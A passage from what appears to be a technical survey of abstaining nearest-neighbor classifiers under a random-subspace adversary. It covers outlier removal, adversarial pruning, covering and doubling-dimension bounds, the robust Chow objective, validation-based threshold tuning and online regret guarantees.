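This can easily happen when the adversary controls nearly all of the dimensions. Suppose n2 = 512 and n3 = 500, so n2 − n3 is 12, and τ is one twentieth of r. The exact probability for one training point is then about 0.005%. With 10,000 wrong-class points at distance r, the union bound is about 52%.

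The danger would remain even with a tighter proof. If the 10,000 points lie in independent random directions, the adversary can reach at least one of them on about 40% of draws. With 100,000 points, this rises to more than 99%, because almost every path away from a test point hits a ball when enough small balls surround it.

Balcan and colleagues suggest subsampling as a remedy, which means keeping only a random part of the training set. In the example, keeping 200 wrong-class points instead of 10,000 lowers the bound to about 1%. The rule answers only near the points it has kept, so subsampling is worthwhile only if the smaller set still covers most natural inputs. It also cannot help if the adversary's chance of success with a single point is already too high. In this example, that chance is about 4.5% when τ is one tenth of r.

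### Outlier removal

All of these bounds depend on r. A single mislabelled training point can make r tiny for every test point near it, making the bounds worthless there. The rule therefore first deletes training points that lie closer than σ to another class.

Theorem 24 gives the error bound for the rule with this step. It assumes that, after the deletions, the points of each class lie within a finite number of balls of radius τ/2, and that balls of different classes are at least σ apart. Let N be the total number of balls, and let γ be the probability that a natural test point falls outside the balls of its own class. If τ is small compared with σ, the robust error is at most of the order of

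N · ( cτ / ((σ + τ/2)√(1 − n3/n2)) )^(n2−n3) + N · c0^(n2−n3) + γ.

The proof treats each ball as a single target. Suppose a test point lies in a ball of its own class, and let z be the center of a wrong-class ball. The test point is at least σ from the wrong-class ball, so it is at least σ + τ/2 from z. To get within τ of a training point in that ball, the adversary must come within τ + τ/2 = 3τ/2 of z. The argument for a single training point then applies, with 3τ/2 in place of τ and σ + τ/2 in place of D.

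The bound no longer depends on the sample size m. A million training points in ten clusters count as ten targets if each cluster fits into one ball. For clustered data, this bound handles large m better than subsampling does, because the defender can keep all the points.

The exact formula also shows how large σ has to be. The ratio that now matters is 1.5τ/(σ + 0.5τ):

- If σ = 2τ, the ratio is 0.6, and with 512 features and n3 = 200 the adversary's chance per ball is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.
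- If σ = 1.5τ, the ratio is 0.75 and the chance is 6%, which is useless once there are more than a few balls.
- If σ = τ, the ratio is 1, and the argument gives no protection for any n3.

Outlier removal cleans the training set but does not help with a test point that lies among the training points of another class. Such points contribute to γ, and no choice of σ can bring the guarantee below γ. The theorem assumes that the deletions leave well-separated balls. Deletion guarantees that surviving training points of different classes are at least σ apart, but whether new data have the same gap depends on the distribution.

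### Deleting as few points as possible

The deletion step is simple but wasteful, since it removes both members of every close pair with different labels. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a dense cluster of cats are wrong at random, and that each cat has 100 other training points within σ. A correctly labelled cat survives only if all 100 neighbors are also correctly labelled, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The step would remove nearly the whole cluster, and the rule would then abstain on most of the cats it should recognize.

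In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a method called adversarial pruning, which deletes less of the training data. It keeps the largest subset in which differently labelled points are at least 2ε apart, where ε is the size of the attacks to withstand. In the cluster of cats, it would typically delete only the 5% with wrong labels.

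Finding this subset is a graph problem. Each training point is a node, and an edge joins two points if they have different labels and lie too close together. The goal is to delete as few nodes as possible so that no edges remain. With two classes, standard matching algorithms solve this exactly, in time roughly proportional to n^1.5 for n points if the graph has few edges. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm still separates the classes and deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

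Pruning made an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier harder to attack on all nine two-class datasets that Yang and colleagues tested. They measured how far an attacker has to move a typical correctly classified point to change its predicted label, using an attack that provably finds the shortest such move. Pruning increased this distance by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7. Adversarial training, which adds attacked copies of the training points with their correct labels, made the classifier easier to attack on eight of the nine datasets.

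The proof of Theorem 24 uses only the separation between the surviving balls, so it also works for other ways of deleting points. A defender could replace the one-pass deletion with adversarial pruning at distance σ and keep the same form of guarantee, provided the assumption about the balls still holds. This change should help the abstaining rule more than an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier, because the abstaining rule may have to abstain near a deleted training point, whereas the ordinary classifier uses the label of the next nearest one.

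The choice of the largest possible subset can be unstable even with a lot of data, as Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) point out in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They therefore protect some points from deletion. A training point is protected if its label agrees with a clear majority of its neighbors, and if every training point within a chosen radius has the same clear majority. The algorithm then keeps the largest separated subset that contains all the protected points. With their experimental settings and 2,000 training points, a clear majority means that more than 95% of about 157 neighbors agree.

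On Yang and colleagues' nine datasets, plain adversarial pruning matched Wang and colleagues' method on four and outperformed it on five. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the methods' different targets. Wang and colleagues' method approaches the robustness of the most accurate possible classifier, which may itself be fragile, while adversarial pruning approximates the classifier with the highest possible accuracy under attack.

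### Nearest-neighbor rules that always answer

These pruning methods come from work on nearest-neighbor classifiers that never abstain. The adversary in that work can move a point in any direction, but only by a limited distance ε. This adversary is neither stronger nor weaker than the random-subspace adversary, so a guarantee against one does not imply a guarantee against the other.

Label noise is especially harmful to these classifiers. Wang and colleagues proved that wherever both labels occur with positive probability, a vote among any fixed number k of neighbors loses all its robustness as the training set grows. Every small neighborhood eventually contains many separate groups of k training points. By chance, one group will have all positive labels and another all negative, so an attacker can change the outcome with a tiny move.

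This problem does not show up in accuracy. If the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the accuracy of a plain nearest-neighbor rule still converges to at least 82% as data is added, even while its robustness disappears. Without outlier removal, the thresholded rule has a similar weakness, because wrongly labelled points gradually fill the space around every test point and r shrinks toward zero.

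Voting among many more neighbors solves the problem in theory. Wang and colleagues proved that the classifier becomes as robust as the most accurate possible one if the number of neighbors k grows at least as fast as √(d · n · log n), where d is the dimension and n the number of training points. For 512 features and 50,000 points, this is about 17,000 neighbors, before any constant factor. They considered such values too large for practical use, so they turned to pruning.

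Without noise, a single neighbor is enough. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) showed that if two classes are more than 2ε apart, the nearest-neighbor rule's accuracy against attacks slightly smaller than ε approaches 100% as the training set grows. They also proved that adversarial pruning followed by nearest neighbors approaches the best achievable accuracy under attack for any distribution, even if the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues had left this guarantee open.

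Separation alone does not make every method robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give the example of a histogram classifier, which divides the space into cells and takes a majority vote in each. Positive examples fill the interval from 0 to 0.25, and negative examples the interval from 0.5 to 1. The classifier labels the empty cell between them "negative" by default. An attacker who can move a point by 0.1 can push many positive examples into this cell, and accuracy under attack falls to 80% if the classes are equally common. If the classifier abstained in empty cells, none of these attacks would produce a wrong label.

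Later work gave more precise results for short-range attacks. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) shows that if two classes are a distance d0 apart, the nearest-neighbor rule classifies every training point correctly under any attack of size up to d0/2. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) replaces the single attack radius for the whole dataset with a different goal, finding the most robust classifier among those with the highest possible accuracy. Points far from the other class therefore get more protection than points close to it.

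The thresholded rule does better than d0/2 at the same task, because an attacker must come within τ of a wrong-class point to get a wrong label, and no attack shorter than r − τ can do this in any direction. For small τ the protected distance is almost r, about twice the distance possible with a rule that always answers. This agrees with Tramèr's result that abstention can at most double the range of attacks a classifier withstands. The much larger gain against the random-subspace adversary comes from the randomness of its directions.

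That randomness also means that extra dimensions make the defender safer against the random-subspace adversary if n3, τ and r stay the same. The robust error can be tiny even with a handful of training points, although with so few the rule would abstain on most ordinary inputs. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), by contrast, the number of training points in the guarantee grows exponentially with the dimension d. The paper assumes that some classifier withstands every attack that changes each coordinate by at most δ, for data with coordinates between 0 and 1. It proves that the nearest-neighbor rule then reaches 99% accuracy against attacks half that size, given at least 37 · (1/δ)^d training points, with 1/δ rounded up to a whole number. For δ = 0.1 and 512 dimensions, that is 37 × 10⁵¹² points.

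## Keeping the rule from abstaining on ordinary inputs

Lowering the threshold τ reduces the robust error, but at τ = 0 the rule abstains on every input. A low robust error is therefore useful only if the natural abstention rate is also low.

Suppose a share p of the natural data lies within τ of an unattacked test point. Without outlier removal, the rule abstains on that point only if all m training points fall outside this neighborhood, which has probability (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.1%, this probability is 37% with 1,000 training points and 0.7% with 5,000. The defender can lower this probability by collecting more data or raising τ, but both also raise the bound on the robust error.

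### Covering the data with small balls

Balcan and colleagues limit the natural abstention rate with a covering condition, Definition 5 in the journal version. Suppose that N balls of radius τ/2 together contain at least a share 1 − δ of the natural feature vectors, and that each ball contains at least a share β. The balls may overlap. By Theorem 6, if

m ≥ (1/β) · ln(N/γ),

then with probability at least 1 − γ the rule abstains on at most a share δ of natural inputs. Here γ is the risk of drawing an unlucky training set, and δ is the share of inputs outside the balls. (In the error bound with outlier removal, γ had a different meaning, close to that of δ here.)

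The proof is short:

1. A single training point misses a given ball with probability at most 1 − β. All m of them miss it with probability at most (1 − β)^m, which is no more than e^(−βm).
2. By a union bound, the chance that at least one of the N balls stays empty is at most N · e^(−βm). For m ≥ (1/β) · ln(N/γ), this is at most γ.
3. If no ball is empty, every test point in a ball shares it with a training point. Two points in a ball of radius τ/2 are at most τ apart, so the rule answers.

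This is the coupon collector's problem of how many random coupons a person must draw to own every kind. Collecting N equally likely kinds takes about N · ln N draws on average, so the theorem's sample size is close to the smallest possible for N balls of equal mass.

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* required many more training points than the journal version. Its proof used a lemma that applies to every ball in feature space, so the required sample grew with the number of features n2. The argument needs only N balls chosen before the sampling, so the journal version could drop that factor.

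The same data can satisfy the condition in several ways. Suppose nine clusters each contain 10% of the data and 100 rare clusters each contain 0.1%. If each cluster fits into one ball, covering all of them with γ = 0.05 takes about 7,700 training points. Covering only the nine large clusters takes 52, but then the guarantee allows the rule to abstain on up to 10% of natural inputs. Those abstentions would all fall on the rare clusters, which matters if the rare cases are important.

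Theorem 6 concerns only whether the rule answers, and the answer may be wrong if a ball contains both cats and dogs. Outlier removal can also leave parts of the space uncovered, because deleting the only training point in a ball leaves the ball empty. A defender who sets σ above zero needs every ball to have a training point left after the removal.

In high dimensions, the covering condition can require a larger threshold than the rule needs. Suppose a class's feature vectors form a round Gaussian cluster in 512 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. A ball containing 95% of the cluster has a radius of about 24, so Theorem 6 with one ball requires a τ of about 48. But two random points in the ball are usually much closer together than its diameter. With 5,000 training points from the cluster, a typical test point is about 29 from its nearest training point, and the rule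 would answer on nearly all natural inputs with τ = 31. The adversary's chances change abruptly as τ approaches the separation r, so a guarantee against him may be possible with τ = 31 but not with τ = 48.

### Ten classes on ten axes

Both guarantees hold at once in an example with ten features and ten equally common classes. Each class's feature vectors lie in a ball of radius 0.15, centered at (1, 0, …, 0) for the first class, (0, 1, 0, …, 0) for the second, and so on along each axis. The threshold is τ = 0.3.

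Ten balls cover all the data, so N = 10, β = 0.1 and δ = 0. For γ = 0.05, Theorem 6 requires 10 · ln 200 training points, which rounds up to 53. With probability at least 95%, the rule then answers on every natural input. An exact count shows that 51 points would be enough, so the theorem's bound is nearly tight here. If the sample misses a ball, the rule abstains on that entire class, which is 10% of the data.

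The centers of any two balls are √2 apart. A test point and a training point of another class can each be up to 0.15 closer to the other's center, so r is at least √2 − 0.3, or about 1.11. For an adversary with one random line, the bound from the cone argument gives

E_adv ≤ 53 · (0.3/1.11)⁹ ≈ 0.0004.

The exact Beta probability lowers this to about 0.0001. The impossibility theorem still applies to these data. Without abstention, attacks on at least one class would succeed with probability at least 1/2 − δ for any δ > 0, no matter how small and far apart the ten balls are.

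The example works for any number of features, with one class per axis. The table keeps τ = 0.3 and γ = 0.05.

| Features and classes | Training points needed | Bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 94% |
| 5 | 24 | 13% |
| 10 | 53 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 120 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ % |

The number of training points grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but the adversary's chance of reaching any one training point falls by a factor of nearly four with each added feature. With three features, the result guarantees almost nothing.

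### Doubling dimension

Real feature vectors may not fall into a few tight clusters. If they are spread out more evenly, the number of small balls needed to cover them depends on how many dimensions they occupy, which can be far fewer than n2. Balcan and colleagues measure this with the doubling dimension. A distribution has doubling dimension d if doubling the radius of any ball centered at a point in its support multiplies the share of the data inside the ball by at most 2^d.

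Data spread evenly along a line segment have doubling dimension 1, since a ball with twice the radius contains at most twice as much of the segment. Data spread evenly over a flat disc have doubling dimension 2, and the pattern continues in higher dimensions. A flat ten-dimensional sheet of feature vectors has doubling dimension 10 even if it lies in a 512-dimensional space.

Isolated clusters also raise the doubling dimension. Suppose one input in a million belongs to a tiny cluster, and all other data lie at about the same distance from it. A ball around the cluster that stops just short of the other data contains a millionth of the data, and a ball with twice the radius contains all of it. The doubling dimension is then at least 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

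Let D be the diameter of the data, the largest distance between any two natural feature vectors. Theorem 8 requires

m ≥ (2D/τ)^d · ( d · ln(4D/τ) + ln(1/γ) ).

With probability at least 1 − γ, every natural input then has a training point within τ, so the rule abstains on none of them. The proof constructs the balls for Theorem 6:

1. A ball of radius D around any natural point contains all the data. Each halving of the radius keeps at least a share 1/2^d of what was inside. A ball of radius τ/2 therefore contains at least a share (τ/2D)^d of the data (Lemma 9).
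2. Pick natural points one after another, each at least τ/2 from all earlier picks, until no such point remains. Balls of radius τ/2 around the picks now cover the data.
3. Balls of half that radius around the picks do not overlap, and each contains at least a share (τ/4D)^d of the data. There can be at most (4D/τ)^d picks (Lemma 10).
4. Apply the argument for Theorem 6 with β = (τ/2D)^d and N = (4D/τ)^d.

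The lemmas assume that the radius τ is D divided by a power of two. For other values of τ, the defender can round down to the next such radius, which increases the required sample size by a factor of at most roughly 2^d.

The 2020 preprint stated the theorem with 2D/τ in place of (2D/τ)^d. Its proof omitted the exponent in the last step, where it used τ/2D as the share of the data in each ball. With d = 10, D = 4τ and γ = 0.05, the preprint's formula gives 246 training points and the corrected formula gives about 33 billion.

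The corrected figure is often very pessimistic. If the data evenly fill a ten-dimensional ball of diameter D = 4τ, a test point at the center has 1/1,024 of the data within τ, so about 3,100 training points give it a 95% chance of an answer. Points near the surface have fewer neighbors and need more training data, but far less than 33 billion points. The exponent d is unavoidable for data of this kind because the share of the data within τ of the center is (2τ/D)^d, but the theorem raises too large a number to that power.

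### How many training points are enough, and how many are too many

Coverage sets a minimum for m, and the union bound on the robust error sets a maximum. If the defender wants a robust error of at most ε, the bound for a subspace of dimension n3 allows

m ≤ ε · ( r√(1 − n3/n2) / (cτ) )^(n2−n3), with c = √e.

As the threshold τ shrinks, the minimum grows roughly like (1/τ)^d and the maximum like (1/τ)^(n2−n3). If d is smaller than n2 − n3, the maximum grows faster, so the minimum is below the maximum when τ is small enough. With just enough data for coverage, the bound on the robust error is proportional to τ^(n2−n3−d), apart from a logarithmic factor, so under the same condition it goes to zero as τ does.

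The condition d < n2 − n3 is equivalent to d + n3 < n2, the usual geometric condition for two random flat objects of dimensions d and n3 to miss each other in n2-dimensional space. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line almost never meets a given curve (1 + 1 < 3) but often meets a given surface (1 + 2 = 3). Likewise, the adversary's subspace usually misses the other classes if the dimensions of the data and the subspace add up to less than the dimension of the feature space.

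Even when d is less than n2 − n3, some thresholds may leave no room between the minimum and the maximum. The table uses 512 features, d = 10, D = 2r, γ = 0.05 and a target robust error of 1%. Its minimum comes from Theorem 8 and its maximum from the exact Beta probability.

| Adversary's dimensions n3 | Threshold τ | Fewest training points | Most training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | r/2 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
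| 450 | r/2 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| 450 | r/8 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 450 | r/16 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 10³³ |

With n3 = 450, the adversary typically gets within 0.35 r of any given training point, so a threshold of r/2 fails even with a single wrong-class point. At r/8, the maximum sample size is still below the minimum. The maximum exceeds the minimum only around r/16, where the sample sizes are too large to collect in practice. The condition on d therefore shows that a workable threshold exists, but not that it is practical.

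When adversaries control most of the dimensions, the maximum does matter, and Theorem 6 indicates how far a defender can safely subsample the training set. If 20 balls of equal mass cover the data, 120 points are enough for γ = 0.05, so keeping 200 out of 10,000 is safe. If it takes 100 such balls, the defender needs about 760 points, and a subsample of 200 would probably leave some balls empty.

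A defender with a trained network can measure the abstention rate directly, without estimating N, β or d, by taking natural inputs that weren't used to build the rule and counting how many have no surviving training point within τ. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error of the measured rate is at most half a percentage point. The measurement includes the effect of outlier removal and avoids the slack in the covering argument. The theorems are still useful for predicting how the rate would change with more data or a smaller threshold.

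### When only the abstention region changes

Good coverage can make both error and abstention small, but a defender who adjusts only the threshold must still trade one against the other. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves such a trade-off for binary classifiers. The paper's measure of nominal error counts abstentions on clean data, but its measure of adversarial error does not count abstentions, so a classifier that always abstains has zero adversarial error and the largest possible nominal error.

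Al Makdah and colleagues keep the boundary between the two classes fixed and enlarge the region where the classifier abstains. Each point added to the region loses its label, which raises the nominal error if the label was right and leaves it unchanged if the label was wrong. The adversary also has fewer places where he can get a wrong label. Increasing robustness this way therefore worsens nominal performance. They also tested the trade-off on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

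Their setting differs from the random-subspace model in two ways. They treat classification as a hypothesis test in which the probability density of each class is known, whereas the thresholded nearest-neighbor rule has only a finite training sample. They also do not specify how the adversary chooses his moves or how far he can move. Their theorem therefore gives the direction of the trade-off but not the level of protection that a particular abstention rate provides, which the bounds of Balcan and colleagues do give.

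The two results are compatible. Changing τ resizes the abstention region without moving the nearest-neighbor boundaries, so the thresholded rule has the same trade-off, but both errors can still be small. In the example with ten axes, the rule answers on all natural inputs and the adversary almost never succeeds. Lowering τ further would reduce robust error by at most 0.04 percentage points and would eventually make the rule abstain on natural inputs.

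A defender can avoid the trade-off by changing the feature map. A map that packs each class more tightly lets the defender lower τ without abstaining more often, and one that moves the classes farther apart reduces the robust error at the same τ. If the feature map and training set are fixed, the defender has to decide how many extra abstentions to accept for a given reduction in robust error, for example by minimizing a weighted sum of the two rates.

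## Choosing the distance threshold from data

The bounds on robust error and abstention show which thresholds can work, but they depend on quantities that a defender rarely knows, such as the number of covering balls. The defender can instead choose the threshold τ with a simple search over held-out validation inputs. This search finds a nearly optimal τ because τ is a single number, and raising it can only increase the robust error and reduce the abstention rate. The guarantee does not depend on the number of features. Choosing thresholds for a stream of changing tasks is harder.

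### Fixing an abstention budget

The simplest procedure starts from the largest natural abstention rate the defender will accept. Suppose this rate is 2%, and he has 10,000 natural inputs that he didn't use to build the rule. He computes each input's distance to its nearest surviving training point, sorts the distances, and sets τ to the 9,801st smallest.

A new input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 10,001 possible ranks among these distances. The chance that it lies beyond τ is therefore at most 200 in 10,001, just under 2%. This is an average over validation sets, and the true abstention rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points.

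The procedure needs no labels or simulated attacks. It also makes the robust error about as low as the budget allows, because a larger τ would only make attacks easier.

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the abstention rate can jump when the threshold τ changes slightly. If 10% of natural inputs come from a tight cluster whose nearest training point is almost exactly 3 units away, lowering τ from 3.01 to 2.99 raises the abstention rate by ten percentage points. Then there may be no threshold whose abstention rate is close to the budget, and a small shift in the data can push the rate far above it.

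A more basic weakness is that setting τ by a budget doesn't account for how much robustness each extra abstention adds. The adversary's chance of success rises sharply from almost zero to almost one as τ increases past the closest distance he typically gets to a training point. A defender whose budget puts τ just above that distance would probably accept a few more abstentions to bring τ below it, if he knew this.

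### The robust Chow objective

Balcan, Blum and colleagues therefore combine the two rates into one loss:

l(τ) = E_adv(τ) + c · D_nat(τ), with c > 0.

The robust Chow objective is named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. The constant c is the weight of an abstention on a natural input relative to a robust error. With c = 0.1, the defender accepts up to ten percentage points of extra abstention to lower the robust error by one point.

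The 2020 preprint inverts this exchange rate. It suggests c = 1/2 for a defender willing to accept one extra percentage point of abstention for a two-point drop in error. That defender should set c = 2, because at c = 1/2 a half-point drop is already enough.

Choosing c also requires an estimate of how common attacks are, because E_adv assumes that every input is under attack and D_nat assumes that none is. Suppose a share q of inputs is attacked, and an abstention costs a times as much as a wrong label. Leaving aside natural errors and forced abstentions, the expected cost per input is q · E_adv + (1 − q) · a · D_nat. Dividing by q gives the robust Chow objective with

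c = a · (1 − q) / q.

If an abstention counts as a hundredth of an error, c is 0.01 when half of the inputs are attacked and 0.99 when only one in a hundred is. Even abstentions that are much less harmful than errors matter a lot when attacks are rare, because the model abstains on natural inputs to guard against attacks that seldom happen.

At τ = 0 the rule abstains on everything, so its loss is c. A rule that never abstains has a loss of at most 1, so when c ≥ 1, abstaining on everything is no better than never abstaining.

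### Why both rates are monotone

Lemma 14 in the journal version states that E_adv never falls and D_nat never rises as τ increases. The proof uses the fact that τ does not affect which training point is nearest. If an unattacked input has a training point within τ, it also has one within any larger threshold, so the rule still answers. If the adversary can move a test point so that its nearest training point has a wrong label and lies within τ, the same move works for any larger threshold.

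This argument requires the outlier-removal distance σ to stay fixed. For fixed τ, the abstention rate is also monotone in σ, since a larger σ only deletes more points, but the robust error can fail to be. Many defenders would want to tune σ as well, and the preprint suggests doing so, on the mistaken grounds that both rates are monotone in σ.

Suppose the test point is a cat at the origin of a plane, and τ = 2. The training data are a cat at (1, 0) and two dogs at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). With σ = 0, the nearest training point is the cat, so the rule classifies the test point correctly unless the adversary interferes. With σ = 1, the cat and the dog beside it are too close together, so the rule deletes both. The remaining dog is 1.5 from the test point, within the threshold τ, so the rule labels the test point a dog even without an attack.

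This cannot happen when σ exceeds 2τ, because balls of different classes then do not overlap. When σ is smaller, the defender should treat it as an unstructured parameter and try a short list of values.

### A guarantee from validation data

Monotonicity turns the tuning problem into one of the oldest in statistics, estimating a distribution function from a sample. The defender holds out N labelled inputs and proceeds as follows:

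1. For each input i, record the distance d_i to its nearest surviving training point. The rule abstains on the input exactly when d_i > τ.
2. For each input, draw a random subspace and compute t_i, the smallest threshold at which the adversary can get a wrong label in that subspace. By Lemma 14, he succeeds exactly when t_i ≤ τ.
3. Choose the τ that minimizes the share of inputs with t_i ≤ τ plus c times the share with d_i > τ.

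The measured loss can fall only at one of the values d_i, so the search has at most N + 1 candidates, counting zero.

To compute t_i, the defender must find, for each wrong-class training point, the closest place in the subspace where that point is the nearest training point. Each search is a convex optimization problem in n3 variables. A faster alternative is to ignore the other training points and take the shortest distance from the subspace to any wrong-class point, which requires only a projection for each point. The resulting value is never larger than the true t_i, so it can overstate the robust error but not understate it.

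In step 3, the first share estimates the distribution function of t, and the second estimates 1 minus the distribution function of d. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of such an estimate at all values of τ simultaneously. Its three authors proved it in 1956, and Massart found the best constant in 1990. In the form given by *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), the largest gap between the empirical and the true distribution function is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

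Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

This formula does not depend on the distribution. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) derives the formula by bounding the highest value of a random process built from the empirical distribution function.

Applying the inequality to both rates, with failure probability δ/2 for each, replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(4/δ). The measured loss is then within (1 + c) · Δ of the true loss at every threshold. The chosen threshold's true loss therefore exceeds the lowest possible true loss by at most 2 · (1 + c) · Δ.

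For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Δ is 1.48 percentage points. With c = 0.1, the loss from tuning is then at most 3.3 percentage points. Guaranteeing a loss below one point takes about 106,000 validation inputs. If the guarantee must also cover 20 candidate values of σ, Δ rises only to 1.92 points at N = 10,000.

This guarantee follows from Lemma 14 and a standard inequality, but Balcan, Blum and colleagues don't state it as a theorem. It needs no assumption about n2, the density of the data, or the size of τ relative to the separation r. It requires validation inputs that are independent of one another and of the training set, and a separate random subspace for each input. Drawing several subspaces per input reduces the noise in the robust error but doesn't increase N.

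The bound is also a worst case, because it must hold for rates near 50%, where sampling noise is largest. If the true robust error is 0.2%, the rate measured on 10,000 inputs at a fixed threshold has a standard deviation of 0.045 percentage points, far less than 1.48.

### When the tasks keep changing

Balcan, Blum and colleagues study a harder problem in which test data arrive in T batches of b inputs each, and the defender must set a threshold τ for each batch before seeing it. After each batch, the defender learns its loss function l_t(τ) and can adjust the threshold for the next one. The defender's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the defender's average loss approaches that of the best fixed threshold.

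Regret bounds are not always needed when batches change over time. If each task is drawn independently from a fixed distribution of tasks, the defender can pick one random input from each past task and apply the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with N equal to the number of tasks. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (2024) extends such inequalities to samples whose distributions differ. But an accurate estimate for past tasks is of little use if future tasks can differ from them arbitrarily. Regret bounds address this case.

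With no restriction on the sequence, the defender cannot succeed. Suppose c = 1 and each batch contains one input. In some rounds, every threshold above a value a lets the adversary win, and every threshold below a incurs no loss. In other rounds, every threshold below a causes an abstention, and every threshold above it incurs no loss. Someone trying to hurt the defender can always place a in the middle of the interval of thresholds that have incurred no loss so far, and toss a coin to choose the kind of round.

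The defender loses each round with probability 1/2 whatever threshold he chooses, so his expected loss after T rounds is T/2. But there is always some threshold that would have avoided every loss. After 20 rounds, the interval of such thresholds is about a millionth of its original length, and the defender could not have predicted where it would be.

This example is difficult because the jumps of the loss functions cluster around the best threshold. *Dispersion for Data-Driven Algorithm Design, Online Learning, and Private Optimization* (Balcan, Dick and Vitercik, 2017) defines a condition that rules this out. A collection of T functions, each smooth apart from some jumps, is (w, k)-dispersed if every ball of radius w contains jumps from at most k of the functions. For a single parameter, such a ball is an interval of length 2w.

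Random jumps satisfy the condition if their distribution isn't too concentrated. If T jumps are independent and none has a density above κ, then with high probability every interval of width w contains at most about Twκ of them, plus a term of order √T. With 10,000 jumps spread uniformly between 0 and 1, an interval of width 0.01 contains about 100.

### The exponential forecaster

For dispersed losses, a simple randomized method works:

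1. Give every threshold between 0 and a maximum R the same weight.
2. Draw τ_t at random, with probability proportional to the current weights.
3. When the batch's loss function l_t is known, multiply the weight of every threshold τ by e^(−λ · l_t(τ)), where λ > 0 is a fixed learning rate.
4. Return to step 2 for the next batch.

The weights of thresholds that have done badly shrink exponentially fast. If the loss functions are piecewise constant, the method needs to store only one weight for each interval between jumps.

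The proof compares two estimates of the total weight at the end. Let H be the largest possible loss in a round, and let L bound the slope of the loss functions between jumps. Over all T rounds, a threshold within w of the best one, τ*, loses at most Hk + TLw more than τ* does, because at most k functions jump in between and the others change by at most Lw. These nearby thresholds start with a share of about w/R of the total weight, so the final total cannot be too small. On the other hand, the total shrinks in every round in which the defender expects a large loss. Both can be true only if the defender's total loss is close to that of τ*. With a suitable λ, Balcan, Dick and Vitercik get an expected regret of order

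H · ( √(T · log(R/w)) + k ) + TLw.

The first term is the extra loss from having to find the right neighborhood. For losses between 0 and 1, T = 10,000 and w = R/1,000, it is about 0.019 per round when calculated with explicit constants. On some sequences of losses, no method does better than this by more than a constant factor.

The method needs full feedback, meaning the loss at every threshold, not just the one the defender used. The abstention rate is easy to compute at every threshold from the nearest-neighbor distances. To compute the robust error, the defender needs the true label of every input in the batch, including those on which the rule abstained, and must calculate or simulate what the random-subspace adversary could have done.

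The guarantee is weaker if the learner sees only the loss of the threshold he chose in each round. For one parameter, Balcan, Dick and Vitercik prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this exponent is the best possible. For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464, compared with 100 for √T.

### The regret theorems for the abstaining rule

Applying the forecaster to the robust Chow objective requires showing that E_adv has a bounded slope and that the jumps of D_nat are dispersed. Theorems 17 and 18 in the journal version rely on these two facts.

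The slope of E_adv is the rate at which new subspaces become useful to the adversary as τ grows, and it follows from the same density that gave the error bound. For thresholds up to a maximum τ_max well below r, it is at most of order

m · τ_max^(n2−n3−1) / r^(n2−n3).

The abstention rate jumps whenever τ passes the nearest-neighbor distance of an input in the batch. If the data density in feature space is at most κ, the expected number of jumps in an interval of width w is at most of order κ · b · m · w · τ_max^(n2−1) per batch. This bounds the chance that some training point lies in a spherical shell of thickness w around the test input.

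When the defender can measure the robust error only on sampled subspaces, E_adv has jumps as well. Corollary 28 bounds the expected number of jumps in the same way, for any adversary whose distribution over subspaces has a bounded density.

The 2020 preprint combines these ingredients into the regret bound

O( √( n2 · T · log( κRTmb / (δ · r^(n2−n3)) ) ) ),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R bounds the distance between any two training points. Its assumptions were less useful than those of the journal version. The preprint required τ to be much smaller than m^(−1/n2), which is the typical order of nearest-neighbor distances when data fill the feature space. At such small thresholds the rule abstains on nearly every input. The journal version instead lets the search run up to τ_max and uses m^(−1/n2) as a guide for how large τ_max has to be.

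The factor n2 makes the guarantee slow to take effect. Guaranteeing an average regret of at most ε takes on the order of n2/ε² rounds, multiplied by the logarithm. With 512 features and ε = 0.05, n2/ε² is about 200,000. The logarithm can also be large because it contains r^(n2−n3). With r = 0.5 and n3 = 1, this part contributes about 354, which brings the total to more than 70 million rounds.

The true regret is probably much lower. The forecaster tunes only one number, and its general regret bound grows with the number of tuned parameters, not the number of features. Substituting the interval width from the preprint's proof into that bound gives the logarithm without the extra factor of n2, so the dimension should matter only through the logarithm.

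*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* also uses the forecaster for ordinary validation data. The defender runs it on T validation rounds and then picks one of the thresholds τ_1, …, τ_T at random. The expected loss of this choice is within the order of √(n2/T · log(…)) of the optimum. For T = 10,000 and 512 features, √(n2/T) alone is 23 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points for the direct search with c = 0.1. The direct search is simpler and better for independent data from one distribution.

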